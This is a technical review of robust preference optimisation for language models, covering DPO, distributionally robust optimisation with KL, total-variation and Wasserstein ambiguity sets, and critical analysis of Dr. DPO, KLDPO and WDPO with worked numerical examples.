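# Robust preference optimisation for language models, from preference pairs to rankings

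## Preference data, DPO and training for the worst case

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model can already continue text and, in most cases, follow instructions, and it now learns from judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. Annotators, users or other models supply the judgements, and developers often use datasets that somebody else collected for another purpose. Some of the judgements are wrong, and others were right for the people who gave them but do not fit the people who later use the model. Robust preference optimisation is a family of changes to the training loss that limit the damage from both problems.

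Most of the work concerns preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one of them as preferred to the other. (Some datasets rank longer lists of responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which handles those, reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when the list has two items.)

### From a label to a loss

A label records only which response won. Learning from it takes an assumption about how labels arise, and the common one is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability of a label depends on the difference between the two rewards:

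$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model predicts some label noise even when every annotator is careful, mostly on close pairs. Under the model, labels split evenly between two equally good responses, and when the rewards differ by 2, the worse response still gets 12% of the labels. Robust methods guard against noise that the model does not predict, such as mistakes that are as common on easy pairs as on close ones.

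The older way to use such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels, then train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before the preference stage. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and reference models, a measure of difference defined below. The penalty keeps the trained model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

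Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the second step of RLHF. The model that best trades reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the equation also works in the other direction, as an expression for the reward:

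$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to that under the reference model, is the implicit score g(y) of the response. The margin m is the implicit score of the preferred response $y_w$ minus that of the rejected response $y_l$, and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed label:

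$$g(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad m = g(y_w) - g(y_l), \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this quantity over the dataset. This average is the nominal loss, which is computed as if the observed data and labels were correct. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF, and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

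The shape of the loss explains much of what goes wrong with bad labels. At the first training step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin m is 0 and every example has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, whether its label is good or bad. If a dataset held many labels for the same pair, the loss would be lowest where σ(m) equals the share of labels in favour of the preferred response. With a single label that share is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum. Only the end of training and the other examples, which share the same parameters, limit the margin.

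Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO gradient weights each pair in proportion to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start of training and approaches 1 when the margin m is large and negative. They report that removing this weight can make the model degenerate. So even ordinary DPO, with no added robustness, concentrates on the pairs that the implicit scores put in the wrong order.

For example, a dataset might contain three pairs whose margins are 2, 0.5 and −1.5 at some point in training. The last column uses the fact that reversing the label of a pair with margin m changes the margin to −m and raises the loss by exactly m.

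| Pair | Margin | Probability of the observed label, σ(m) | Nominal loss | Gradient weight, σ(−m) | Loss with the label reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.974 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.182 | 1.701 | 0.818 | 0.201 |

The mean loss is 0.767. Pair 3 accounts for 74% of the total loss and 62% of the gradient weight, and it raises the mean above 0.693, the loss at the start of training.

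Margins of this size correspond to large changes in probability. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of e²⁰, roughly 485 million. Small changes to each token (the word fragments a model reads and writes) can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, a shift of about 5% per token is enough. A negative margin, as in pair 3, means only that the odds have moved towards the rejected response compared with the reference model. The trained model may still give the preferred response the higher probability.

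### Which part of an example may be wrong

A preference pair has three ingredients, and its probability is a product of three factors:

P(example) = P(prompt) × P(response pair given prompt) × P(label given both)

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses this factorisation to define its own robust method and to classify earlier ones. Each factor can differ between training and deployment for different reasons. P(prompt) shifts when a model trained mostly on coding questions starts answering patients' questions. P(response pair given prompt) shifts when the responses in the data come from a model other than the one being trained, as they usually do in public datasets. P(label given both) shifts when annotators make mistakes, or when careful annotators prefer different responses than the eventual users would.

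Prompt-level robustness means robustness to changes in the first factor, the distribution of prompts. Pair-level robustness covers errors in individual preference pairs, most often in their labels, with the prompt held fixed. In the formula, this is nearly always a change in the last factor. Dataset-level robustness covers changes in the joint distribution, so prompts, responses and labels can all change together. Jian and Yang keep the middle factor fixed because an offline dataset already contains its candidate responses, and they add a further level for the shares of different user groups. Fixing the middle factor keeps the mathematics manageable, but it is less realistic because the deployed model's responses may differ from those in the dataset.

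Researchers classify existing methods differently. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, also distinguish dataset, prompt and preference-pair robustness before they turn to uncertainty in the ranking of a fixed list. They describe Dr. DPO, a 2025 method that gives less weight to implausible pairs, as robust to perturbations of the dataset distribution. Jian and Yang list it as robust at the preference level only. Their "overall" column includes only KLDPO and WDPO, which build their sets of possible distributions around the whole preference distribution. Wu and colleagues seem to classify methods by the distribution that appears in the formulas, while Jian and Yang seem to go by the kind of error a method is meant to handle. Wu and colleagues also describe a 2025 total-variation method by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic in two ways.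 They list it under "data / prompt distribution shift" in a table, but in an appendix they describe it as covering the joint training distribution, including prompts.

Some of this confusion arises because, in many preference datasets, each prompt occurs once, with one pair of responses and one label. Doubling an example's weight then also doubles its prompt's weight, so dataset-level and prompt-level reweighting are the same. Reweighting also cannot reverse a label, because the reversed label never occurs in the data and has no weight to increase. The protection a method offers therefore depends at least as much on the changes it allows as on the level at which it operates.

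### A game against an adversary

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes those changes explicit. Write P̂ for the observed distribution, which puts equal probability on each example in the dataset, and θ for the parameters of the model. Ordinary training solves the first problem below, and DRO the second:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\ \max_{P\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

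Here z is an example and $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions considered possible. We can read the second problem as a game in which the learner picks θ, and an adversary who sees θ then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ with the largest expected loss. The learner therefore picks the θ that makes this largest expected loss as small as possible. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the adversary's half of the game "nature's subproblem". This is the hard part because a naive solution would search over infinitely many distributions at every training step. Much of the work in this field is finding ambiguity sets for which the adversary's best reply has a short formula.

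The idea goes back to 1958, when Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It lies between two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises the expected loss under a distribution assumed to be known. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the loss in the worst outcome, which, as Kuhn and colleagues note, can make it too cautious for practical use.

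In discrepancy-based DRO, the most common form in preference optimisation, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of P̂, so ρ limits how far the adversary can move from P̂. When ρ is zero, the set contains only P̂ and DRO is ordinary training. The effect of a very large ρ depends on the distance used. For the Wasserstein distance, *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius equal to the greatest distance between any two scenarios reduces DRO to classical robust optimisation, in which the adversary may put all the probability on the single worst scenario.

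Training for the worst case guarantees only that, if the deployment distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, the loss there will be no higher than the worst-case loss. In exchange, the learner gives up some performance on the observed data to prepare for distributions that may never occur. The guarantee also doesn't determine how large the radius ρ should be. Kuhn and colleagues describe a case in which P̂ approaches the true distribution as data accumulate, so the radius can shrink to zero. Preference data may not behave this way, because a larger sample from the same careless annotators or unrepresentative users brings P̂ closer to the wrong distribution. A radius meant to cover this sort of error should stay about as large as the error, and somebody has to estimate or guess how large that is.

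### Three distances and what each permits

The choice of distance decides what the adversary can do with the budget. Three distances account for nearly all of the robust DPO literature.

The KL divergence compares probabilities example by example:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, \hat P) = \sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

The KL divergence of P from P̂ is infinite if P gives any probability to an example that P̂ does not contain. An adversary with a KL budget can therefore only reweight the observed examples. An earlier review, also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), says that KL can "suppress" an observed scenario but cannot "pop" one that was absent. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) considers this a defect because the KL set leaves out too many relevant distributions. For preference data, this objection is strong if the worry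 is new kinds of prompt, but weaker if the dataset already contains the right examples in the wrong proportions.

The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, or equivalently half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat P) = \max_{B}\,\big|P(B) - \hat P(B)\big| = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|P(z) - \hat P(z)\big|$$

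This distance runs from 0 to 1, and a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability to wherever it does the most harm. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most authors let the adversary move probability only to examples already in the data. With a radius of ρ, the worst case then takes that share of the probability from the examples with the lowest loss and puts it all on the example with the highest. Without the restriction, probability can also move to examples outside the data, and the distance is the same whether a new example is a near copy of an old one or nonsense.

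Total variation is the most natural distance to interpret for label errors. In Peter Huber's contamination model, which is standard in robust statistics, a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary source, so the observed distribution is within total-variation distance r of the clean one. If at most 10% of the labels are wrong, the clean distribution therefore lies in an unrestricted set of radius 0.1. But it may well fall outside the restricted set, because the correct version of a mislabelled pair is not in the data.

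The Wasserstein distance charges for how far probability moves as well as for how much of it moves:

$$W_p(P, \hat P) = \Big(\inf_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\Gamma}\big[d(z,\hat z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of z and ẑ whose two marginals are P and P̂. If P and P̂ are pictured as two piles of sand, Γ specifies how much sand to carry from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and d(z, ẑ) is the length of the trip. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the plan that minimises this average. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two distributions, each concentrated on a different point. The KL divergence between them is infinite however close the points are, while W₁ equals the distance between the points.

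An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can alter the examples themselves, either many slightly or a few a great deal. What counts as slight depends on d, and for text there is no obvious choice. One can measure distance between embeddings (the vectors in which a model represents text), or assign a fixed distance to a flipped label. Zhu and colleagues stress that d is a modelling choice rather than a numerical detail, since a different d produces a different transport plan between the same two distributions. Jian and Yang set d to 1 between any two different user groups, because groups have no natural geometry, and their Wasserstein distance then equals total variation.

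The three-pair dataset shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the adversary takes 0.1 of the probability from pair 1, which has the lowest loss, and moves it either to pair 3 or to a copy of pair 1 with the label reversed. The last column assumes a Wasserstein cost of 1 for reversing a label and an infinite cost for any other change.

| Where the 0.1 goes | Mean loss | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein (W₁) |
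| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 3 | 0.925 | 0.1 | 0.030 | infinite |
| Pair 1 with its label reversed | 0.967 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.1 |

A KL adversary can make only the first move, and a Wasserstein adversary with this transport cost can make only the second. Unrestricted total variation allows both, and they use up the radius at the same rate. Radii from different methods therefore can't be compared directly, even where both papers set ρ = 0.1. In the second row, the most damaging label to flip is, counterintuitively, that of the pair with the largest margin m, because a flip adds exactly m to the loss.

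### What a high loss can mean

Pair 3 has by far the highest loss of the three, but the loss alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. Suppose that most pairs in a larger dataset favour the longer response, and that pair 3 favours a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one. Training on the other pairs has led the model to prefer longer responses, making the margin on pair 3 negative. The label is right, and this example is more useful for training than the other two. Suppose instead that the long answer was correct and the annotator clicked the wrong button. The margin is still −1.5 and the loss still 1.701. With the label corrected, the loss of pair 3 would be 0.201 and the mean over the three pairs 0.267, so the model was already doing well, and each further step on the observed label makes it worse.

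The label may also reflect the annotator's actual preference even though most users would have chosen the other response. Whether this counts as an error depends on whom the model is supposed to serve, which dataset statistics cannot determine.

A high loss is some evidence that a label is wrong. Suppose random slips reverse a tenth of all labels and the current margins equal the true reward differences. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a slip produced the label is then about 33% for pair 3, compared with 1.5% for pair 1. The label of pair 3 is therefore suspect, but it is still twice as likely to be genuine as to be a slip. The assumption about margins is also a strong one, because it relies on the half-trained model's ranking of the two responses, and that ranking is in doubt if pair 3 is a hard but correct example.

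Standard DRO uses worst-case reweighting, which gives high-loss examples such as pair 3 more weight. This helps if the label is correct and the prompt is of a kind that will be common in deployment. If the label is a mistake, the extra weight reinforces the mistake. Favourable reweighting does the opposite, giving high-loss examples less weight on the assumption that they are mislabelled. If pair 3's label is in fact right, this discards the correction it offers. Both approaches are called robust, but the second use of the term is older. Kuhn and colleagues trace "distributional robustness" to Huber, who used it in 1981 for methods that protect an estimate from outliers. They also point out that replacing the worst distribution in the ambiguity set with the best one recovers many of the estimators of classical robust statistics.

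## Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to implausible pairs

Dr. DPO applies favourable reweighting to preference pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced it as a distributionally robust version of DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). The formula favours a nearby distribution on which the model already does well, although they describe the method as optimising against the worst case. This may well be right for noisy labels, but it offers a different kind of protection from the one the name suggests.

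### Poor responses and swapped labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise means poor responses, such as a film review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise means reversed labels, which mark the worse of two reviews as preferred.

The authors added the two kinds of noise at different stages of training. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model to imitate good responses, and the result becomes the reference model. The authors put pointwise noise only into this fine-tuning data, so in practice their pointwise noise is a poor reference model. To create pairwise noise, which is label error, they swapped the two responses in a random share of the preference pairs.

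### Ordinary DPO read as DRO

Their first claim is that ordinary DPO already resists pointwise noise, because it is implicitly a form of DRO. The argument starts from the RLHF objective, with a hard limit η on the divergence from the reference model in place of the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le \eta$$

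The Lagrange multiplier for this limit plays the role of β, and the solution is the same exponential formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. A wider limit goes with a smaller multiplier:

$$\beta^*(\eta) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}}$$

The formula is exact if rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, and otherwise it is an approximation for a small radius η. Quadrupling η halves β. Wu, Xie and colleagues reason that a worse reference model calls for a wider search, so the best β should fall as pointwise noise rises.

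Their experiments support this. On IMDb film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive text, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. When all the fine-tuning data came from the untuned model, a β of 0.01 did better than 0.1. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, the best β fell as they fine-tuned on more of the rejected responses.

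This is useful advice about β, but I would not call it robustness in the ordinary sense, because the learner does the maximising. The distribution is the trained model itself, and the learner picks the one with the highest reward. No adversary picks the distribution, so the loss has no guaranteed upper bound across the set. The paper comes close to conceding this in an appendix, which says the maximised criterion is "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications".

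A larger η helps the model move away from a bad starting point if the reward is right, but it also lets the model follow wrong labels further. With 40% of the IMDb labels swapped, lowering β did not bring performance back to the level reached with clean data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) nevertheless cites the paper as having proved that ordinary DPO is robust to noise in responses, which is more than the argument establishes.

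### Deriving the loss

Dr. DPO is the authors' answer to swapped labels. Write h for the log-likelihood of a pair's label, so that h = log σ(m), the negative of the DPO loss ℓ. The method starts from

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\le\eta'$$

where Q is a reweighting of the observed pairs. Replace the limit with a penalty β′ times the divergence. For any Q, writing out the definition of KL gives

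$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P) = \beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big]-\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*), \qquad Q^*(z)=\frac{\hat P(z)\,e^{h(z)/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[e^{h/\beta'}]}$$

On the right-hand side only the last term depends on Q. It is zero when Q equals Q* and negative otherwise, so Q* is the maximiser and the first term is the maximum. This is the variational formula for KL. Dr. DPO minimises the negative of that maximum:

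$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big] = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\Big\}$$

The second equality shows that Q* moves weight towards the pairs that the model already fits, because maximising a likelihood is the same as minimising a loss. KLDPO maximises the loss, so it moves weight towards the pairs that the model fits poorly.

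The paper's own example has two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, where the second represents a flipped label. With β′ at 0.1, the second pair gets almost no weight, and the weighted sum rises from −1.1 to −0.2, so the loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. The paper nonetheless calls the new weights a worst-case distribution. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) still presents Dr. DPO as a hedge against worst-case noise and groups it with methods that treat every comparison alike.

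The sign also invalidates the paper's main guarantee. Wu, Xie and colleagues state that the loss under any distribution within the radius is at most the Dr. DPO loss, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Their proof bounds the expected log-likelihood from above and then treats that log-likelihood as a loss. For the real loss, the bound fails even under P̂, which lies within every radius. In the three-pair dataset, with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, the mean loss under P̂ is 0.767, which is higher than the Dr. DPO loss of 0.576 at β′ = 1. Adding more copies of the three pairs changes neither loss, so the gap remains as the extra term vanishes.

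Favourable reweighting can still be a good idea. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) traced the instability of worst-case training on real datasets partly to its sensitivity to outliers, which include mislabelled pairs. Optimisation researchers also study the favourable version, called distributionally favorable optimization. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) defines it as taking the best case in the ambiguity set, and gives corrupted data as one motive.

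Dr. DPO is most closely related to the tilted loss of Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*. Their loss has a parameter t, and setting t = −1/β′ gives the Dr. DPO formula exactly. A negative t reduces the influence of outliers, and a positive t increases it. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset at a 40% noise level, training with t = −2 (β′ = 0.5) gave 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later proved guarantees for negative t when the training data contain noisy outliers. These guarantees probably justify Dr. DPO better than the worst-case argument does.

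### What β′ does to the weights

At β′ = 1 the arithmetic is short, because e^h is just σ(m), the probability of the observed label. For the three pairs these probabilities are 0.881, 0.622 and 0.182. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11, and the negative logarithm of their mean gives the loss of 0.576. Other settings of β′ give:

| β′ | Weight of pair 1 | Weight of pair 2 | Weight of pair 3 | Dr. DPO loss | Pair 3's share of the gradient weight |
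| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards infinity | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.767 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.366 | 0.198 | 0.662 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.369 | 0.108 | 0.576 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.324 | 0.028 | 0.460 | 10% |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 0% |

Dr. DPO approaches ordinary DPO as β′ grows. If β′ shrinks towards zero, only the pair with the lowest loss affects training, which would make training useless.

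The last column is the product of two factors. DPO already multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−m), which gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their label. Dr. DPO also multiplies it by a factor proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′), which gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in agreement with their label. The product peaks at a margin of −log β′. At the default of β′ = 1 the peak is at zero, so the model learns most from pairs with a margin near zero and little from pairs with a large margin in either direction.

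The effective radius can change during training even when β′ is fixed. At the first training step, all margins are zero and all weights are equal, so Q* equals P̂ and the radius is zero. In the three-pair example with β′ = 1, the radius has grown to 0.151. The published code also computes the average inside the logarithm over a training batch, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in its batch.

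Fujisawa and colleagues ask whether a flipped label loses all influence on the trained parameters as it becomes more implausible, a property statisticians call redescending. They conclude that Dr. DPO lacks this property and that the influence levels off at a nonzero constant, as in DPO. This is hard to reconcile with the weights above. As m falls, σ(m)^(1/β′) goes to zero, and so does the pair's effect, as long as other pairs keep the average in the denominator above zero. The discrepancy may come from the denominator, because their general formula evaluates the loss on the flipped pairs alone. If the average is also taken over only those pairs, a single flipped pair always keeps its full weight.

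### Results with and without added noise

On IMDb, Wu, Xie and colleagues found that swapping 10% or 30% of the labels made DPO's reward grow more slowly over one epoch. Dr. DPO achieved higher and steadier rewards across several values of β, both with the original labels and with 40% of them swapped.

The main results are for HH. They use Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, after one epoch of fine-tuning and then one of preference training with β at 0.1. Preference accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implicit score. The comparison includes rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

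| Training labels swapped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO leads at every noise level, but its lead over DPO is 2.6 points with no added noise and only 3.6 points at 40%, so it loses accuracy about as fast as DPO does. The Dr. DPO paper attributes the gain on the original data to label errors in HH itself. This is plausible, since Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH is inconsistent.

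Another explanation is that the Dr. DPO loss closely matches the evaluation metric, preference accuracy. At β′ = 1, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average of σ(m), which is a smoothed version of the fraction of pairs in the right order. This match would improve measured accuracy even on clean data.

The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the preferred response in the dataset. When 40% of the labels were swapped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.36% to 49.00%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.67% to 61.65%. It is strange that Dr. DPO did better with corrupted labels, and the paper does not explain it. In a second comparison, at a temperature of 0.7, Dr. DPO rose again, from 53.62% to 56.71%, and DPO barely changed, from 48.30% to 48.49%. Because swapping so many labels had so little effect on DPO's win rate there, the measure is weak evidence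 of robustness to label noise. The tables give single figures without error bars.

Several smaller tests also favour Dr. DPO:

- On Llama 2 13B it won 63.67% of comparisons, against 59.05% for DPO and 60.54% for rDPO.
- On summaries of Reddit posts, at a sampling temperature of 0.5, it won 71.29% against 46.70% for DPO. At a temperature of 1 both did badly, with 27.75% and 21.28%.
- When the authors masked or replaced 5% to 15% of the tokens in HH, its lead in preference accuracy was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. This kind of noise damages the text and leaves the labels alone.

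With 40% of labels swapped, Dr. DPO also stayed slightly closer to the reference model than DPO did (a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32), so its higher win rate did not come from moving further from that model. The best β′ fell as noise increased. The authors recommend a default of 1 but say that other tasks may need a search.

### Correct labels that look like mistakes

Randomly swapped labels are close to the most favourable test for Dr. DPO, because they have no pattern for the model to learn. If the errors are systematic, such as a general bias towards long answers, the model learns the bias early, while the weights are still nearly equal. Dr. DPO then gives less weight to correct labels in favour of short answers. None of the paper's experiments separates difficult or minority pairs from swapped ones.

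Dr. DPO can discount implausible pairs too steeply even when label errors are purely random. Suppose random errors reverse a tenth of all labels and the margins are accurate. Weighting pairs in proportion to the probability that their labels are genuine would give pair 3 about 68% as much weight as pair 1, but Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 gives it 21%. It would give pair 3 the same relative weight if no labels were reversed, because the weights depend on the margins and β′ and don't include an estimate of the noise.

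A better formula would have limited benefit. Luo and colleagues consider a test that uses the true reward difference d and one label to decide whether that label is reversed, assuming it is equally likely beforehand to be reversed or not. Even the best such test errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 38% at a difference of 0.5 and 12% at a difference of 2.

Minority preferences fare worse than difficult ones, especially at the default setting of β′ = 1. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B, 40% prefer B, and the dataset contains many labels for this pair. Ordinary DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of winning. Under Dr. DPO with β′ above 1, the optimal odds are the true odds raised to the power β′/(β′ − 1), which gives A a 69% chance at β′ = 2. At β′ = 1, the objective is the average of σ(m). If σ is A's chance of winning, this average is 0.6σ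 + 0.4(1 − σ), which keeps rising until σ reaches 1, so training pushes the model towards treating the 60–40 split as unanimous.

Raising β′ to 10 brings the optimum back to 61%. But pair 3 then has a weight of 0.303, only slightly below its 0.333 under DPO, so most of the protection against flipped labels is lost.

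## KLDPO and WDPO, the worst case over whole examples

KLDPO and WDPO are versions of DPO with a real adversary, one that raises the loss. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for cases where users' preferences differ from those in the training data, whereas Dr. DPO targets flipped labels. Preferences vary with region, demographic group and language, and they change over time, but a preference dataset records the judgements of one set of people at one moment. If most annotators favour one answer and most later users favour the other, ordinary DPO will teach the model the answer that fewer users prefer, even if every label is correct.

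In their setup, a prompt x comes from a distribution μ, two responses come independently from the same model π₀, and a label c comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\mu(x)\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Both methods apply DRO to the DPO loss, minimising the worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set of radius ρ around this joint distribution. KLDPO measures the radius by KL divergence, and WDPO by Wasserstein distance. The worst-case distribution can differ from the original in prompts, responses and labels together, and it need not follow a Bradley–Terry model. Neither method requires knowing which group an annotator belongs to.

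Suppose that people split 60–40 on every pair and that the split reverses to 40–60 after deployment. The KL divergence between the two label distributions is 0.081, so a radius of 0.081 around the true distribution P covers the reversal as long as prompts and responses stay the same. But if the dataset has only one label per pair, a KL adversary cannot reverse any of the labels. It can only give more weight to pairs whose labels already go against the majority, and these may not resemble the pairs on which opinion will change.

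### Exponential weights

With the model held fixed, each of the n pairs has a known loss ℓᵢ, and the KL adversary only has to choose weights qᵢ that sum to one. It maximises the weighted loss Σqᵢℓᵢ subject to Σqᵢ log(nqᵢ) ≤ ρ. Giving the KL limit a multiplier λ and the sum a multiplier ν, and setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero, yields

$$\ell_i-\lambda\big(\log(nq_i)+1\big)-\nu=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

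A pair's weight therefore grows exponentially with its loss. The multiplier λ has to take the value at which the weights use up exactly the radius ρ, and finding it is a one-dimensional problem:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big\}$$

Xu and colleagues skip this search in training. They replace λ with a fixed temperature τ, so the user sets τ and never specifies a radius. A high temperature keeps the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the worst pairs. For the three pairs with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, the results are:

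| τ | Weight of pair 1 | Weight of pair 2 | Weight of pair 3 | Radius in use | Weighted loss | Penalised loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards infinity | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.271 | 0.501 | 0.061 | 1.010 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 0.236 | 1.244 | 1.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.886 | 0.671 | 1.548 | 1.213 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.099 | 1.701 | 1.701 |

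The last two columns are both robust losses. The weighted loss is the value of the exact objective at the radius in use. The penalised loss is the weighted loss minus τ times the KL divergence. It equals τ times the log of the mean of exp(ℓ/τ), or 1.008 at τ = 1. Both losses have the same gradient, the weighted average of the pairs' own gradients, if the radius stays fixed in the first and the temperature stays fixed in the second.

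The published pseudocode minimises the weighted loss at a fixed temperature, but does not specify whether the gradient passes through the weights. If it does, each pair's gradient is multiplied by 1 + (ℓᵢ − weighted loss)/τ. At τ = 1 this factor is −0.12 for pair 1, so training would increase the loss on a pair that the model already gets right.

The pseudocode also subtracts the mean loss from every ℓᵢ before taking the exponential, which has no effect once the weights are normalised to sum to one. Yet Xu and colleagues describe gathering losses from all the GPUs specifically to make this mean less noisy. That would be pointless with normalised weights, so the code probably leaves them unnormalised. For the three pairs at τ = 1, they would then average 1.27 instead of 1.

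The effect of a temperature also depends on the spread of the losses. In their experiments with Llama models, Xu and colleagues set β to 0.01 and τ to between 0.005 and 0.1. Suppose one pair's odds have not moved since the start of training, and another's have moved by a factor of e¹⁰ towards the preferred response. With β at 0.01, the second pair's margin is 0.1, and the two losses are 0.693 and 0.644. The first pair gets 1.6 times the weight of the second at τ = 0.1, and about 17,000 times at τ = 0.005. If the losses in a batch differ by this much, a training step at the lowest temperature depends on a handful of the batch's 128 pairs.

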